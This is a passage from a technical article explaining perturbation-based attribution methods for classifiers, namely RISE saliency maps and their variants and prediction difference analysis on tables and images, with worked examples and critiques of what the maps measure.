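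| Same error, subtracting the mean score first | 0.002 | 0.021 |

At p = 0.5, a fish stands out from the background by no more than the typical error, so the plain map is mostly noise. Subtracting the mean score first makes the fish stand out by about eight times the error. Lowering p to 0.1 helps even more, and the two remedies work together. Subtracting the mean helps most when scores are high and nearly constant, which is when the plain formula performs worst.

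A high p also spreads importance to pixels that don't affect the score. As shown earlier, a cell's importance exceeds the mean score by (1 − p) times its effect, so at p = 0.9 the difference is only a tenth of the effect. Sakowicz demonstrates this with a picture of a dog and a cat. As p rises, the cell containing the dog and an irrelevant cell get more similar importance in the map for "dog", because more of the masks show both.

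Sakowicz's maps of a bull mastiff contain a more misleading error. At a high p, the map for "bull mastiff" had its lowest values over the dog's eyes and snout, which the classifier also associates with Shih-Tzus and pugs. When the rest of the dog is nearly always visible, showing the face mainly raises the probability of the other breeds, and the softmax then lowers that of "bull mastiff". A reader could easily conclude that the face counts against the prediction or does not matter. The maps at low p did not have these low values over the face, and they scored better when Sakowicz restored the image in order of importance.

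More of the image is visible than p suggests, because interpolated masks dim many pixels without hiding them. Sakowicz dimmed 50 random photographs uniformly and found that 40% of the original brightness was enough for the classifier to rank the original top class first in 90% of them. A pixel with a mask value of 0.4 may therefore be effectively visible to the classifier.

Blank masks become a problem again when p is low. On a 3 by 3 grid with p = 0.1, they make up about 39% of all masks. Redrawing them avoids wasted queries, and Sakowicz found that it made maps settle faster, especially early in the run. But it also raises the average share of visible cells, from 0.10 to about 0.16 in this example. Code that still divides by 0.10 will return importance values about 1.6 times too high, although their order will not change.

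### The replacement value

A general form of masking mixes the original image X with a replacement image A, in proportions given by the mask M:

M ⊙ X + (1 − M) ⊙ A

Ordinary RISE is the case in which A is zero.

*Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* compares five choices of the replacement image A: black, grey, white, the colour that preprocessing turns into zero, and a heavily blurred copy of the image. Each map used 16,384 masks, and the researchers left out any photograph whose maps had not converged, so sampling noise should explain little of the difference between maps. Changing A changed how many of the people the map highlighted in one photograph, and moved the emphasis from a bird's left wing to its feet in another. The paper concludes that RISE depends heavily on the replacement image, but its evidence is four striking cases of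 this kind, and it does not measure how common they are.

No replacement is clearly best, but some, such as a blur too light to hide the object, are clearly bad. Running the classifier once on the replacement image A alone will catch a blur that is too light, since the score for the class should be close to zero. But a replacement with a low score isn't necessarily neutral, because the masked regions can still suggest another class.

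The choice of replacement also depends on the data. In a tissue slide, a black or single-colour patch looks unlike anything seen under a microscope, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* warns that such patches distort the attributions. For weather data, *GeoXplain* replaces hidden parts of a field with a smoothed version of the same field, which avoids creating a region of zero temperature or humidity. When there is no obvious choice, comparing a map made with a constant colour to one made with a strong blur shows which regions depend on the replacement.

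### Getting more from each query

Several methods keep RISE's random masking but change the masks, the statistic or the goal. Not all of them use fewer queries than RISE, and some measure something different.

Sakowicz's method, VRISE, changes the shape of the masks. It scatters random points over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest point, forming irregular polygons called Voronoi cells. It uses many such meshes in place of RISE's random offsets and softens the edges with an adjustable blur. On the 50,000 ImageNet images, with as many masks as RISE, VRISE improved deletion scores by 7% to 8% and insertion scores (the reverse measure, where higher is better) by about 1%. For ResNet50, the highest point of the map fell inside the object's box in 86.0% of cases, compared with 87.3% for RISE. VRISE did better when cells were large. In the test on 200 photographs, it raised this hit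 rate from 71% to 76% with a 16-cell mesh and p = 0.5.

These are gains in quality for the same number of queries, but making the polygons takes longer than making square grids. Sakowicz was surprised that blur strength mattered far more than cell shape. In ordinary RISE, the grid size determines the blur, so setting them independently may be a simpler improvement, which he proposes as a future experiment.

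He also ran the classifier with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, which can nearly halve the running time. On 500 images, this changed the maps' insertion and deletion scores by less than 0.5% on average. A few individual maps changed by as much as 25%, so lower precision is safer for averages over a dataset than for one important image.

Fel and colleagues changed the statistic in 2021, using Sobol indices, a tool that engineers use to find which inputs drive the output of a simulation. The total Sobol index of a cell is the share of the score's variance that remains, on average, when every other cell is held fixed:

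T = E( variance of the score when only this cell changes ) / total variance of the score

In the three-cell image, the total variance is 0.107. When cell 1 is visible, switching cell 2 on and off moves the score between 0.4 and 0.9, a variance of 0.0625. When cell 1 is hidden, cell 2 changes nothing, so the variance is 0. The average of the two variances is 0.031, and dividing it by the total variance gives cell 2 an index of 0.29. Cell 1 has an index of 0.85, and cell 3 has exactly 0. The indices add up to more than 1 because those of cells 1 and 2 each include the full joint effect of the two cells.

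A standard way to estimate the index is to start from a set of random masks, change one cell at a time and record the squared change in score. With 32 starting masks and 49 cells, this takes 32 × 50 = 1,600 queries. Fel and colleagues also spread their masks more evenly than chance would, which reduces the sampling error. Squaring removes the sign, so a cell that halves the probability of a class gets a positive index, just like one that raises it. The map can therefore locate influential regions but can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

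In 2022, Novello and colleagues used a different statistic, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It measures whether pairs of masked copies that both show or both hide a cell tend to have similar scores. With a suitable measure of similarity, HSIC is zero only if the cell's visibility and the score are independent, so it can detect a cell that makes the scores more variable without changing their mean, which RISE would miss. As in RISE, each query provides information about every cell, so the number of queries need not grow with the number of cells. HSIC values have no sign either.

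Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, changed the goal. They argue that many users need only a small set of regions that supports the prediction, and their method, TRACE, searches for one directly. In their tests on ImageNet, it divides the image into 64 regions, and each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of masks that each keep exactly k regions.
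2. Score every masked image and keep the best-scoring masks.
3. Raise the probability of drawing the regions that appear often in those masks.

After a fixed number of rounds, TRACE returns the best mask it has tested. The number of queries it needs is the number of rounds times the batch size, regardless of how many regions there are. A greedy search adds the most helpful remaining region at each step, so ranking all 64 regions takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 queries.

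Gu and colleagues tested TRACE on two models that answer questions about pictures, using RePOPE, a benchmark for wrong answers about which objects are present. Acting on a single TRACE mask repaired 94% of cases for one model and 96% for the other, which is good evidence that the masks find regions the answers depend on. But the masks can't replace a RISE map, because TRACE looks for the combination of regions with the highest score. It may return a combination that works for an odd reason, and it gives no value to a region it left out, even if that region would have served equally well.

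### What to report with a map

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* treats an explanation as something that needs testing in its own right. It asks whether the explanation is faithful to the model, stable across scanners and stains, and clinically plausible, and it counts preprocessing details and known failure modes among the things that developers should disclose. Applied to RISE, these demands suggest stating the following with any published map:

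- the model and its version, the class, and whether the score is a probability or a logit
- the number of masks, the grid, the keep-probability, and any redrawing of blank masks
- the replacement value, and whether masking came before or after preprocessing
- the software, the divisor, and any correction for the mean score
- the correlation between maps from independent sets of masks
- the mean score of the masked copies and the lowest and highest values in the map

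A report of these details can be short, as in this invented example: "ResNet50, softmax probability of 'goldfish'; two sets of 4,000 masks, 7 by 7 grid, p = 0.25; grey replacement before preprocessing; mean score subtracted before weighting; correlation between sets 0.93; mean score 0.41; map values from −0.06 to 0.22."

Judging stability across scanners also requires the correlation between maps made with different sets of masks. Suppose maps of the same slide from two scanners correlate at only 0.60. If maps from two sets of masks on a single scan correlate at 0.62, sampling noise accounts for nearly all of the disagreement, and using more masks will reduce it. If they correlate at 0.95, the map depends on the scanner.

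## How prediction difference analysis works on a table of features

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko introduced prediction difference analysis for tables in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008). Each row of a table describes one case, such as a patient, and each column holds one feature, such as age. The method explains the prediction for one row at a time and works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

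Let x be the row, Aᵢ the feature in question and y the class. The model gives the class a probability p(y | x) when it has the whole row. The probability with Aᵢ unknown is p(y | x \ Aᵢ), where the backslash means "without". In its simplest form, the prediction difference is

p(y | x) − p(y | x \ Aᵢ)

A positive difference counts as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it. Querying the model once gives p(y | x), but the probability without the feature is harder to compute.

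### Making a feature unknown

Marking the value as missing takes the fewest queries, one per feature. Robnik-Sikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models*, the manual for an R package that implements the method, warns that the result then depends on how well the model's software handles missing values. Some software fills the gap with the column's most common value. If the row already had that value, the prediction stays the same, and the feature gets a score of zero even if the model relies on it heavily.

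Another option is to retrain the model without the column, but the new model may learn the same information from other columns. Zintgraf and colleagues list retraining among the 2008 paper's strategies, but that paper describes only marking the value as missing and averaging. Štrumbelj and Kononenko report in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010) that they used retraining in a related 2009 method and then gave it up.

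The third option, and the usual one, is to keep the model and average its predictions over the feature's possible values. For a feature with values a₁, a₂ and so on, the exact average is

p(y | x \ Aᵢ) = Σ p( Aᵢ = aₛ | x \ Aᵢ ) · p( y | x with Aᵢ = aₛ )

The sum runs over all values aₛ of the feature. Each term is the model's prediction with aₛ in that feature's column, multiplied by the probability of aₛ among rows that match x in every other feature.

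If the model's probabilities are correct, this average equals the prediction of an ideal model that never had the feature. Real models are imperfect, so averaging and retraining without the feature give different results. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, compared the two methods on simulated credit records, for which they could calculate the right answer. For retraining, they fitted separate models to the default outcomes, with and without a group of features. For averaging, they fitted a regression that predicted the full model's probabilities from the remaining features, which is a way of learning the exact average. The regression was more accurate, provided the full model was accurate too.

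The difficulty with the exact average lies in the weights. In a table with ten yes-or-no features, the other nine can take 512 combinations, so a table of 1,000 rows has about two rows for each. Nobody can estimate a reliable frequency from two rows. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko therefore use the feature's frequencies in the whole table:

p(y | x \ Aᵢ) ≈ Σ p( Aᵢ = aₛ ) · p( y | x with Aᵢ = aₛ )

This is marginal sampling done in full, with every value included once and weighted by how common it is. The result equals the exact average if the feature is independent of all the others. Zintgraf and colleagues call the approximation "very crude" for images.

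It can be crude for tables too. Suppose half the patients in a table have a disease, and two tests each come back positive for 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. The tests err independently. For a patient with two positive results, a perfectly accurate model gives a probability of disease of 0.988. With one positive and one negative result, it gives 0.5. If the result of test 1 is unknown and test 2 is positive, the correct probability is 0.9.

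| Weights used | Weight on a positive test 1 | Weight on a negative test 1 | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, given that test 2 is positive | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Overall frequencies | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The overall frequencies give half the weight to conflicting test results, although only 18% of patients with a positive test 2 have them. The average therefore comes out too low, and test 1 looks more important than it is. The approximation requires the tests to be independent across the whole table. These tests are independent among the ill and among the healthy, but two good tests for the same disease are never independent when both groups are combined.

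Some columns depend on each other by definition. Sudjianto and Burakov's credit records contain a card's balance, its limit and its utilization, which is the balance divided by the limit. With exact weights, removing utilization alone always gives a difference of zero, because the other two columns determine it. With overall frequencies, the average would include records that no applicant could have. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid both problems by removing the three columns together.

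### Numerical features

A column such as age or income has too many values to try each one. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) describes dividing the column's range into intervals, using the midpoint of each as a replacement value, and weighting it by the share of the data in that interval.

For example, suppose a model gives a 78-year-old patient a 0.50 probability of heart disease, and the age column has three intervals:

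| Age | Share of patients | Midpoint | Prediction at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 | 50% | 30 | 0.05 |
| 40 to 60 | 30% | 50 | 0.15 |
| 60 to 80 | 20% | 70 | 0.40 |

The average is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.15, so age accounts for a difference of 0.35. The calculation uses 0.40 instead of 0.50 for the patient's own interval because the midpoint is eight years below the patient's age. Narrower intervals would reduce this kind of error but need more queries. The package chooses the intervals with ReliefF, an algorithm that rates how well a feature separates similar cases of different classes.

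### Three ways to measure the difference

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko define three measures of the change in the prediction:

- The probability difference is p(y | x) − p(y | x \ Aᵢ).
- The information difference is log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y | x \ Aᵢ), in bits.
- The weight of evidence is log₂ odds(y | x) − log₂ odds(y | x \ Aᵢ), also in bits.

One bit of information difference means the probability has doubled, and one bit of weight of evidence means the odds have doubled. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of a loan applicant whose probability of default rises from 10% to 20% when the model has the applicant's record of revolving credit. The odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the weight of evidence is log₂ 2.25, or 1.17 bits. Sudjianto and Burakov use natural logarithms, which give 0.81. The table compares the three measures for this applicant and for other probability changes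 of the same size.

| Without the feature | With the feature | Probability difference | Information difference | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.17 | −1.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 3.61 |

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko recommend weight of evidence, and the table shows two of its advantages. The top two rows describe the same applicant, once for the class "default" and once for "no default". The weight of evidence only changes sign, while the information difference goes from 1.00 to −0.17, so the size of the information difference depends on which class the user explains. Weight of evidence is also sensitive to changes near certainty. In the bottom row it is the largest of the four, while the information difference is the smallest.

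Weight of evidence also has a meaning outside machine learning. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) derives it from Bayes' rule, by which the log odds of a hypothesis after some evidence equal the log odds before it plus

log( P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | hypothesis false) )

A feature's weight of evidence compares how common its value is within a class and outside it, among rows that agree on every other feature. If a positive test has a weight of 2 bits for an illness, the result is four times as common among ill patients as among otherwise identical healthy ones. This is true only if the weight is exact and the model's probabilities are correct.

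The simplest case is the naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent within each class and multiplies their probabilities. Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023), in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*, show that each feature's weight of evidence in this classifier is the log ratio of its value's probabilities in the two classes, so it doesn't depend on the other features. For either medical test above, this is log₂(0.9/0.1), or 3.17 bits. The exact average of 0.90 also gives 3.17 bits, but the overall frequencies give 4.80.

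Lemaire and colleagues use the overall frequencies in their proof and still get the right ratio, because they write naive Bayes in a form that divides by each feature's overall frequency and omits the usual rescaling of the class probabilities to total 1. In that form, the patient with two positive tests would have a "probability" of disease of 1.62. For a classifier that outputs proper probabilities, using the overall frequencies is still an approximation, even if the classifier is naive Bayes.

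The order of the steps also matters. The method averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm of the odds, so code that averages logits computes a different quantity. Sudjianto and Burakov illustrate this with two equally likely cases whose natural log odds are 0 and 4, which average to 2. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98. Their mean is 0.74, which gives log odds of only 1.05.

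### Avoiding infinite values

If a model gives a class a probability of exactly 1, the odds are 1/0 and the weight of evidence is infinite. Decision trees often do this, since every training example in a branch may belong to one class. The method therefore applies a Laplace correction, which moves each probability slightly towards an even split between the classes:

p → (pN + 1) / (N + K)

N is the number of training examples and K is the number of classes. With 16 examples and two classes, a probability of 1 becomes 17/18, a probability of 0 becomes 1/18, and a probability of 0.5 is unchanged. The correction shrinks as the number of training examples grows.

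With the correction, the procedure for a whole row is as follows:

```
inputs:  row x
         f, a function that returns the probability of the chosen class
         the values of each feature (or interval midpoints)
             and their frequencies in the training data
         N training examples, K classes

full = f(x)
for each feature i:
    average = 0
    for each value a of feature i:
        copy    = x with feature i set to a
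        average = average + frequency of a times f(copy)
    evidence[i] = log2 odds(corrected full) - log2 odds(corrected average)
return evidence
```

The procedure uses no random sampling, so the same row and model always give the same result, without the noise found in a RISE map. Its errors come from the replacement values, their weights and the intervals, and running it longer does not reduce them.

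### Four features by hand

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko illustrate the method with four yes-or-no features, A1 to A4. The class is 1 if A1 is true and A2 equals A3, and 0 otherwise, so A4 is irrelevant. The model always predicts the class correctly, and each feature is true in half the cases. The row to explain is (1, 0, 0, 1), which the model assigns to class 1 with probability 1.

The method removes A1 by querying the model with A1 = 1 and A1 = 0 and averaging the two predictions, 1 and 0, to get 0.5. Changing A2 makes it differ from A3, which lowers the prediction to 0, so the average for A2 is also 0.5. The same is true of A3. Changing A4 doesn't affect the prediction.

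| Feature removed | Prediction with its own value | Prediction with the other value | Average | Probability difference | Information difference | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 4.09 bits |
| A2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 4.09 bits |
| A3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 4.09 bits |
| A4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

All three measures identify the features that matter. The weight of evidence of 4.09 bits corresponds to a training set with one example of each of the 16 possible rows. The corrected probability for the full row is 17/18, which gives odds of 17, and the odds without A1 are 1, so the weight is log₂ 17 = 4.09 bits. The information difference in the table is uncorrected because neither probability is zero; with the correction, it would be 0.92 bits.

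Without the Laplace correction, the weight of evidence would be infinite, so its size here comes entirely from N. If the same perfect model had been trained on 1,000 examples, each relevant feature would get log₂ 1001, or 9.97 bits, even though its predictions would be identical. When predictions are at or very near 0 or 1, weights of evidence are therefore not comparable between models trained on different amounts of data. Such predictions also make the results sensitive to poor calibration and rounding of the scores.

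The weights also don't add up to the evidence in the whole row. A quarter of all rows belong to class 1, so when no features are known, its corrected probability is 5/18 and its log odds are −1.38. The full row raises the log odds to 4.09, an increase of 5.47 bits. The four weights add up to 12.26 because A1, A2 and A3 are useful only together, and each gets the credit for completing the set. Sudjianto and Burakov prove that the sum can be too large, as it is here, or too small. A bar chart of the weights therefore doesn't show each feature's share of the prediction.

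### When every feature gets zero

In the row (0, 0, 1, 0), A1 is false and A2 differs from A3, and either is enough to put the row in class 0. Changing A1 leaves A2 and A3 different, and changing A2 or A3 leaves A1 false, so the class stays the same whichever single feature changes. Every average therefore equals the original prediction, and every feature gets zero under all three measures. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko acknowledge this as the method's main weakness.

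It affects a quarter of all possible rows in the example:

| Kind of row | Class | Features with a value other than zero |
|---|---|---|
| A1 true, A2 = A3 | 1 | A1, A2, A3 |
| A1 true, A2 ≠ A3 | 0 | A2, A3 |
| A1 false, A2 = A3 | 0 | A1 |
| A1 false, A2 ≠ A3 | 0 | none |

The rows with the strongest grounds for class 0 are the ones with empty explanations. Štrumbelj and Kononenko make the same point with the expression "1 OR 1". Changing either value alone leaves the result at 1, so removing one value at a time suggests that neither matters. This problem, called saturation, arises because several features are each enough for the prediction. Duplicate columns can also cause it. Sudjianto and Burakov show that, with exact weights, two copies of the same payment record both get zero, since the value of either copy can be inferred from the other.

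The method can handle features that work in combination. Robnik-Šikonja describes an example with three true-or-false features, where the class depends on whether an odd or even number of them are true. Changing any one of the three changes the class, so each gets a probability difference of 0.5, while an irrelevant fourth feature gets zero.

It is unclear how often saturation occurs in real tables. Robnik-Šikonja argues that equally strong redundant features are rare, because a learning algorithm will pick the stronger of two and ignore the other. This argument is convincing for a single decision tree, which picks one feature at each branch, but weaker for models that spread their weight over several correlated columns, as many neural networks and averages of many trees do. He also reports that prediction difference analysis mostly agrees in practice with IME, a slower method that removes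 features in groups as well as one at a time. He suggests comparing the two on a small sample of rows before relying on the faster one.

Users can spot the method's worst failures. If every feature's relevance score is near zero but the prediction is far from the average prediction for the class, the method has missed whatever in the row is responsible.

### Testing the explanations on artificial data

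Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko tested the method on five artificial problems. They had set the rules that decided the class, so they knew the true explanation for every case. For each problem, they trained models with five learning algorithms on 1,000 instances, explained the models' predictions for another 1,000, and measured how far those explanations were from the true ones. Robnik-Šikonja later summarised the result by saying that better models produced better explanations.

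This is to be expected if the explanations reflect the model, as the four-feature example shows. A naive Bayes classifier trained on all 16 rows cannot learn that A2 must equal A3, because each of them taken alone is equally common in both classes. It learns only that class 1 requires A1, and it gives the row (1, 0, 0, 1) a 0.5 probability of being in class 1. Prediction difference analysis then gives A1 a weight of 1.38 bits and the other three features zero. That explanation describes the classifier accurately, even though it is badly wrong about the true rule, which also depends on A2 and A3.

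The distance to the true explanation therefore reflects both the model's errors on the problem and the method's errors in explaining the model. A nearly perfect model makes few errors, so a small distance is good evidence that the method works. With a poor model, a large distance could come from either source. The test also requires problems with known rules. For most real tables, nobody knows the true explanation, so a user cannot tell from the explanation alone whether the model has learned the right thing.

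### Running the method in R

Robnik-Šikonja maintains an R package called ExplainPrediction, in which the method has the name EXPLAIN. The package's entry in R's public archive gives January 2018 as the publication date of version 1.3.0, and a package page built in March 2025 still lists that version. It works directly with models from his CORElearn package and includes a wrapper for some others, among them neural networks and support vector machines. A typical call is:

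```
explainVis(model, trainData, testData, method = "EXPLAIN",
           classValue = "yes", explainType = "WE", naMode = "avg")
```

The `explainType` setting selects weight of evidence ("WE"), information difference ("infGain") or probability difference ("predDiff"), and `naMode` selects averaging or the missing-value mark. `nLaplace` sets N in the Laplace correction. It defaults to the number of rows in `trainData`, and 0 turns the correction off. Users should always set `classValue`, because the package otherwise explains the first class on the list, which may not be the one the model predicted.

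The output is a bar chart. Robnik-Šikonja shows one for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from class of travel, age and sex. The model gave one adult man in first class a 0.32 probability of survival, although he did survive. The chart shows that being male lowered his predicted probability, travelling first class raised it, and being an adult had little influence.

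Thinner bars above these show the average effect of the same values across all passengers in the training data. They show that first class usually helped more than it did for this man, and that being male counted in favour of survival for some passengers and against it for others. The package averages positive and negative effects separately, because strong effects in opposite directions would otherwise cancel out.

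## Prediction difference analysis on images

An image can be treated as a table row with three features for each pixel: its red, green and blue values. Withholding these features one at a time, as in the tabular method, works badly. As with RISE, hiding one pixel among 50,176 hardly changes the score. A pixel's value can also usually be predicted from its neighbours, since a missing pixel in the middle of a blue sky is almost certainly blue. Replacement values drawn from the pixel's overall frequencies will mostly put a speck of some other colour in the sky. Values drawn from the exact distribution given the rest of the image will nearly all match the original, so the difference will be close to zero even if the classifier relies on the sky.

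Zintgraf and colleagues withhold square patches of pixels because patches affect the model's output more than single pixels do and are harder to predict from the surrounding pixels. They also extended the method to units inside a network, which requires white-box access.

### The algorithm

Sampling from the exact distribution would require a model of whole images. Zintgraf and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a pixel depends mostly on a small neighbourhood around it, and that this dependence is the same everywhere in the image. One model of small patches can then be used at every position. They use a multivariate Gaussian, which describes each value in a patch by its mean and each pair of values by how strongly they vary together.

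A case with one missing pixel and one neighbour shows how the Gaussian produces replacements. Suppose brightness has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 60, and adjacent pixels have a correlation of 0.95. If the neighbour's brightness is 200, the missing pixel's distribution has

mean = 120 + 0.95 × (200 − 120) = 196

standard deviation = 60 × √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 19

Marginal sampling would ignore the neighbour and draw from the full range around 120.

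The algorithm's three settings are the width k of the patch it removes, the width l of the larger patch around it, and the number S of replacements it draws. For photographs, Zintgraf and colleagues used k = 10, l = 14 and S = 10. The Gaussian therefore fills in each 10-by-10-pixel patch using a border only two pixels wide.

```
inputs:  image x, 224 by 224 pixels
         f, a function that returns the probability of the chosen class
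         G, a Gaussian model of l by l patches
         k = 10, l = 14, S = 10

full  = f(x)
total = array of zeros, 224 by 224
count = array of zeros, 224 by 224
for each k by k patch w of x:
    border = the l by l patch around w, without w itself
    sum    = 0
    repeat S times:
        copy = x with w replaced by a sample from G, given border
        sum  = sum + f(copy)
    evidence = log2 odds(full) - log2 odds(sum / S)
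    add evidence to total and 1 to count at every pixel of w
return total / count, pixel by pixel
```

The probabilities get the same Laplace correction as in the tabular method.

The patch moves one pixel at a time, so the patches overlap. A pixel well inside the image lies in 100 of them, and its final value is the average of their weights. With ten samples per patch, that average draws on 1,000 queries, which may be why Zintgraf and colleagues saw no significant difference when they used more samples. A pixel in the corner lies in only one patch, so its value is much less reliable. The averaging also blurs the map, because a pixel five columns away from an important one shares half of that pixel's patches and picks up part of its value.

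*Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* (Seo, Oh and Oh, 2018) describes the sampling step differently, with the mean and variance taken from the patch's border pixels. That would fill the hole with random variation around one colour. In Zintgraf and colleagues' description, the user supplies a Gaussian model of whole patches at the start, so the samples can also reproduce gradual changes across the hole. Anyone reimplementing the method should report which version they used.

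### The meaning of a high value

Conditional sampling changes what the map measures. To get a high value, a patch must matter to the class and also be hard to predict from its surroundings. Suppose a patch contains a dog's eye, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 with the eye and 0.3 with plain fur in its place. The weight of evidence then depends on how often the replacement happens to contain an eye:

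| Share of replacements with an eye | Average probability | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.00 bits |
| 50% | 0.60 | 2.58 bits |
| 95% | 0.87 | 0.43 bits |

The classifier is the same in all three rows. Only the model that supplies the replacements has changed.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) give a good argument for this discount in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. Averaging over the conditional distribution gives the probability of the class given only the visible features, and a patch that repeats its surroundings adds no information to them. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses conditional sampling in a related attribution method to avoid implausible inputs. It takes replacement values from the training examples most similar to the input in the features that remain.

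The discount is misleading if the purpose is to find out what the classifier relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier, for example, predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow. A small patch of snow is easy to predict from the snow around it, so a good conditional model will replace it with more snow, and the patch will get a value near zero. Replacing the patch with grey would cause part of this problem too, because the rest of the snow would remain in view. But conditional sampling makes it worse, and the map could miss the fault that an auditor was looking for.

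Zintgraf and colleagues expected more sophisticated generative models to lower the values of predictable pixels even further, which they considered an improvement. An excellent generative model with small patches would leave large parts of the map almost blank, even where the classifier relied heavily on the image. A low value in such a map is therefore not evidence that the classifier ignores that region.

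Marginal sampling does not cause this reduction. Blücher and colleagues note that it breaks the relation between hidden and visible features by design, which allows a causal interpretation of the model's responses, although the inputs are often out of distribution.

### What the maps of photographs showed

Zintgraf and colleagues tried the method on three image classifiers trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG. They compared marginal and conditional sampling on GoogLeNet's correct predictions for photographs of an ostrich and a saxophone. For marginal sampling, they took replacement patches from the same position in other photographs. Conditional sampling gave maps that concentrated more closely on the object. Marginal sampling also gave high values to pixels easy to predict from their neighbours, especially in the saxophone image. The researchers found the same tendency throughout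 their experiments and used only conditional sampling for the rest.

This comparison doesn't show which map better reflects what GoogLeNet does. Conditional sampling gives easily predicted pixels lower values by design, and a classifier may well use pixels outside the object. A patch from another photograph also has visible edges, which could account for some of the high values under marginal sampling.

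To test the effect of patch size, Zintgraf and colleagues varied k on AlexNet, keeping l = k + 4. Removing even a single pixel had a measurable effect, which they had not expected, and the effect was largest for the most sensitive pixels. But it was hard to make sense of which single pixels counted for the class and which counted against it. Larger patches gave smoother maps that were easier to read, but very large patches made the maps blurry, so they chose k = 10 as a compromise. They note that the maps for large patches are not just smoothed versions of those for small ones, since removing 100 pixels together can have an effect that removing each alone does not.

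That compromise may not suit other data. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* recommends testing several mask sizes, because a large mask can remove several features at once and a small one can give unstable estimates.

They also compared maps for AlexNet's scores before and after the softmax. For one photograph of an elephant, the three most probable classes were all kinds of elephant. Before the softmax, the maps for these classes looked similar, since the same features support all three. After it, the maps differed, and the ears stood out as the feature that separated the chosen kind from the others. The map before the softmax is therefore better for finding which features the network uses to recognize an elephant, and the map after it is better for finding why the network chose one kind over the others. Scores before the softmax aren't probabilities and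 have no odds, so the method uses the difference in score instead, and the two sets of maps are in different units.

The signs of the values can also be informative. In GoogLeNet's map for "cockatoo", the bird's face counted for the class and parts of its body counted against it. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that the body supported the network's second most probable class, "white wolf". In a photograph of a hot-air balloon, the basket had by far the highest values in VGG's map. The second most probable class was "parachute", so Zintgraf and colleagues suppose the network had learned to distinguish the two by the square basket. Both explanations are plausible, but they were not tested, for instance by editing out the basket and checking whether the probability of "parachute" rose.

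Nearly all of this evidence is visual. Zintgraf and colleagues chose the photographs in the main text from a small set to show a range of behaviour, and added maps for 34 randomly chosen images in an appendix. They did not measure whether the maps were faithful to the networks.

### Brain scans of HIV patients

Zintgraf and colleagues also applied the method to brain scans from the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam, covering 100 HIV patients and 70 healthy people. Each scan was a map of 902,629 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) showing fractional anisotropy, a measure sensitive to microscopic damage in brain tissue.

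The classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies each voxel's value by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the log odds of HIV. Zintgraf and colleagues trained it on 12 slices of each scan, using the first 70 patients and all 70 controls so that the classes were the same size. Its accuracy was 69.3% in ten-fold cross-validation, which classifies each scan with a model trained without it. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

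For the maps, Zintgraf and colleagues used cubes three voxels wide inside cubes seven voxels wide. A given place in the brain looks similar in every aligned scan, so they also tried letting the replacement values depend on location, and found the results slightly easier to interpret. The maps for HIV patients and healthy people showed distinct patterns, and they varied from person to person. They compared the maps with a common alternative, a picture of the regression's weights, which was more scattered and the same for every patient.

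The smoother appearance is weak evidence for the method, because averaging over overlapping cubes smooths any map. For a logistic regression, there is also a more direct way to see what the map contains. The log odds are a weighted sum of the voxels, so the weight of evidence of a cube is approximately

(1 / ln 2) · Σ wᵢ · (xᵢ − expected xᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of voxel i, xᵢ is its value, and the expected value is the Gaussian's prediction from the surrounding voxels. The formula is approximate because the method averages probabilities rather than log odds. It shows that a voxel with a large weight gets little credit if its value is close to what its surroundings predict. If HIV lowered the values evenly across a wide region, the expected values would fall too, and the map could largely miss the damage.

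Zintgraf and colleagues say they do not claim medical validity for these results and that clinical use would require a better classifier. Their main comparison of the two groups used only scans the classifier got right, and no medical expert assessed the maps. The hospital used two scanner models, and the paper reports that patients and controls were evenly spread across them, but its counts of 121 and 39 people add up to 160 instead of 170.

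### A learned model of patches

A Gaussian is a poor model of photographs, partly because the surrounding pixels change the mean of its samples but not their spread. In the example with one neighbour, the standard deviation is 19 whether the neighbour is part of a clear sky or a hedge. Samples will therefore tend to look too rough in smooth areas and too smooth in rough ones.

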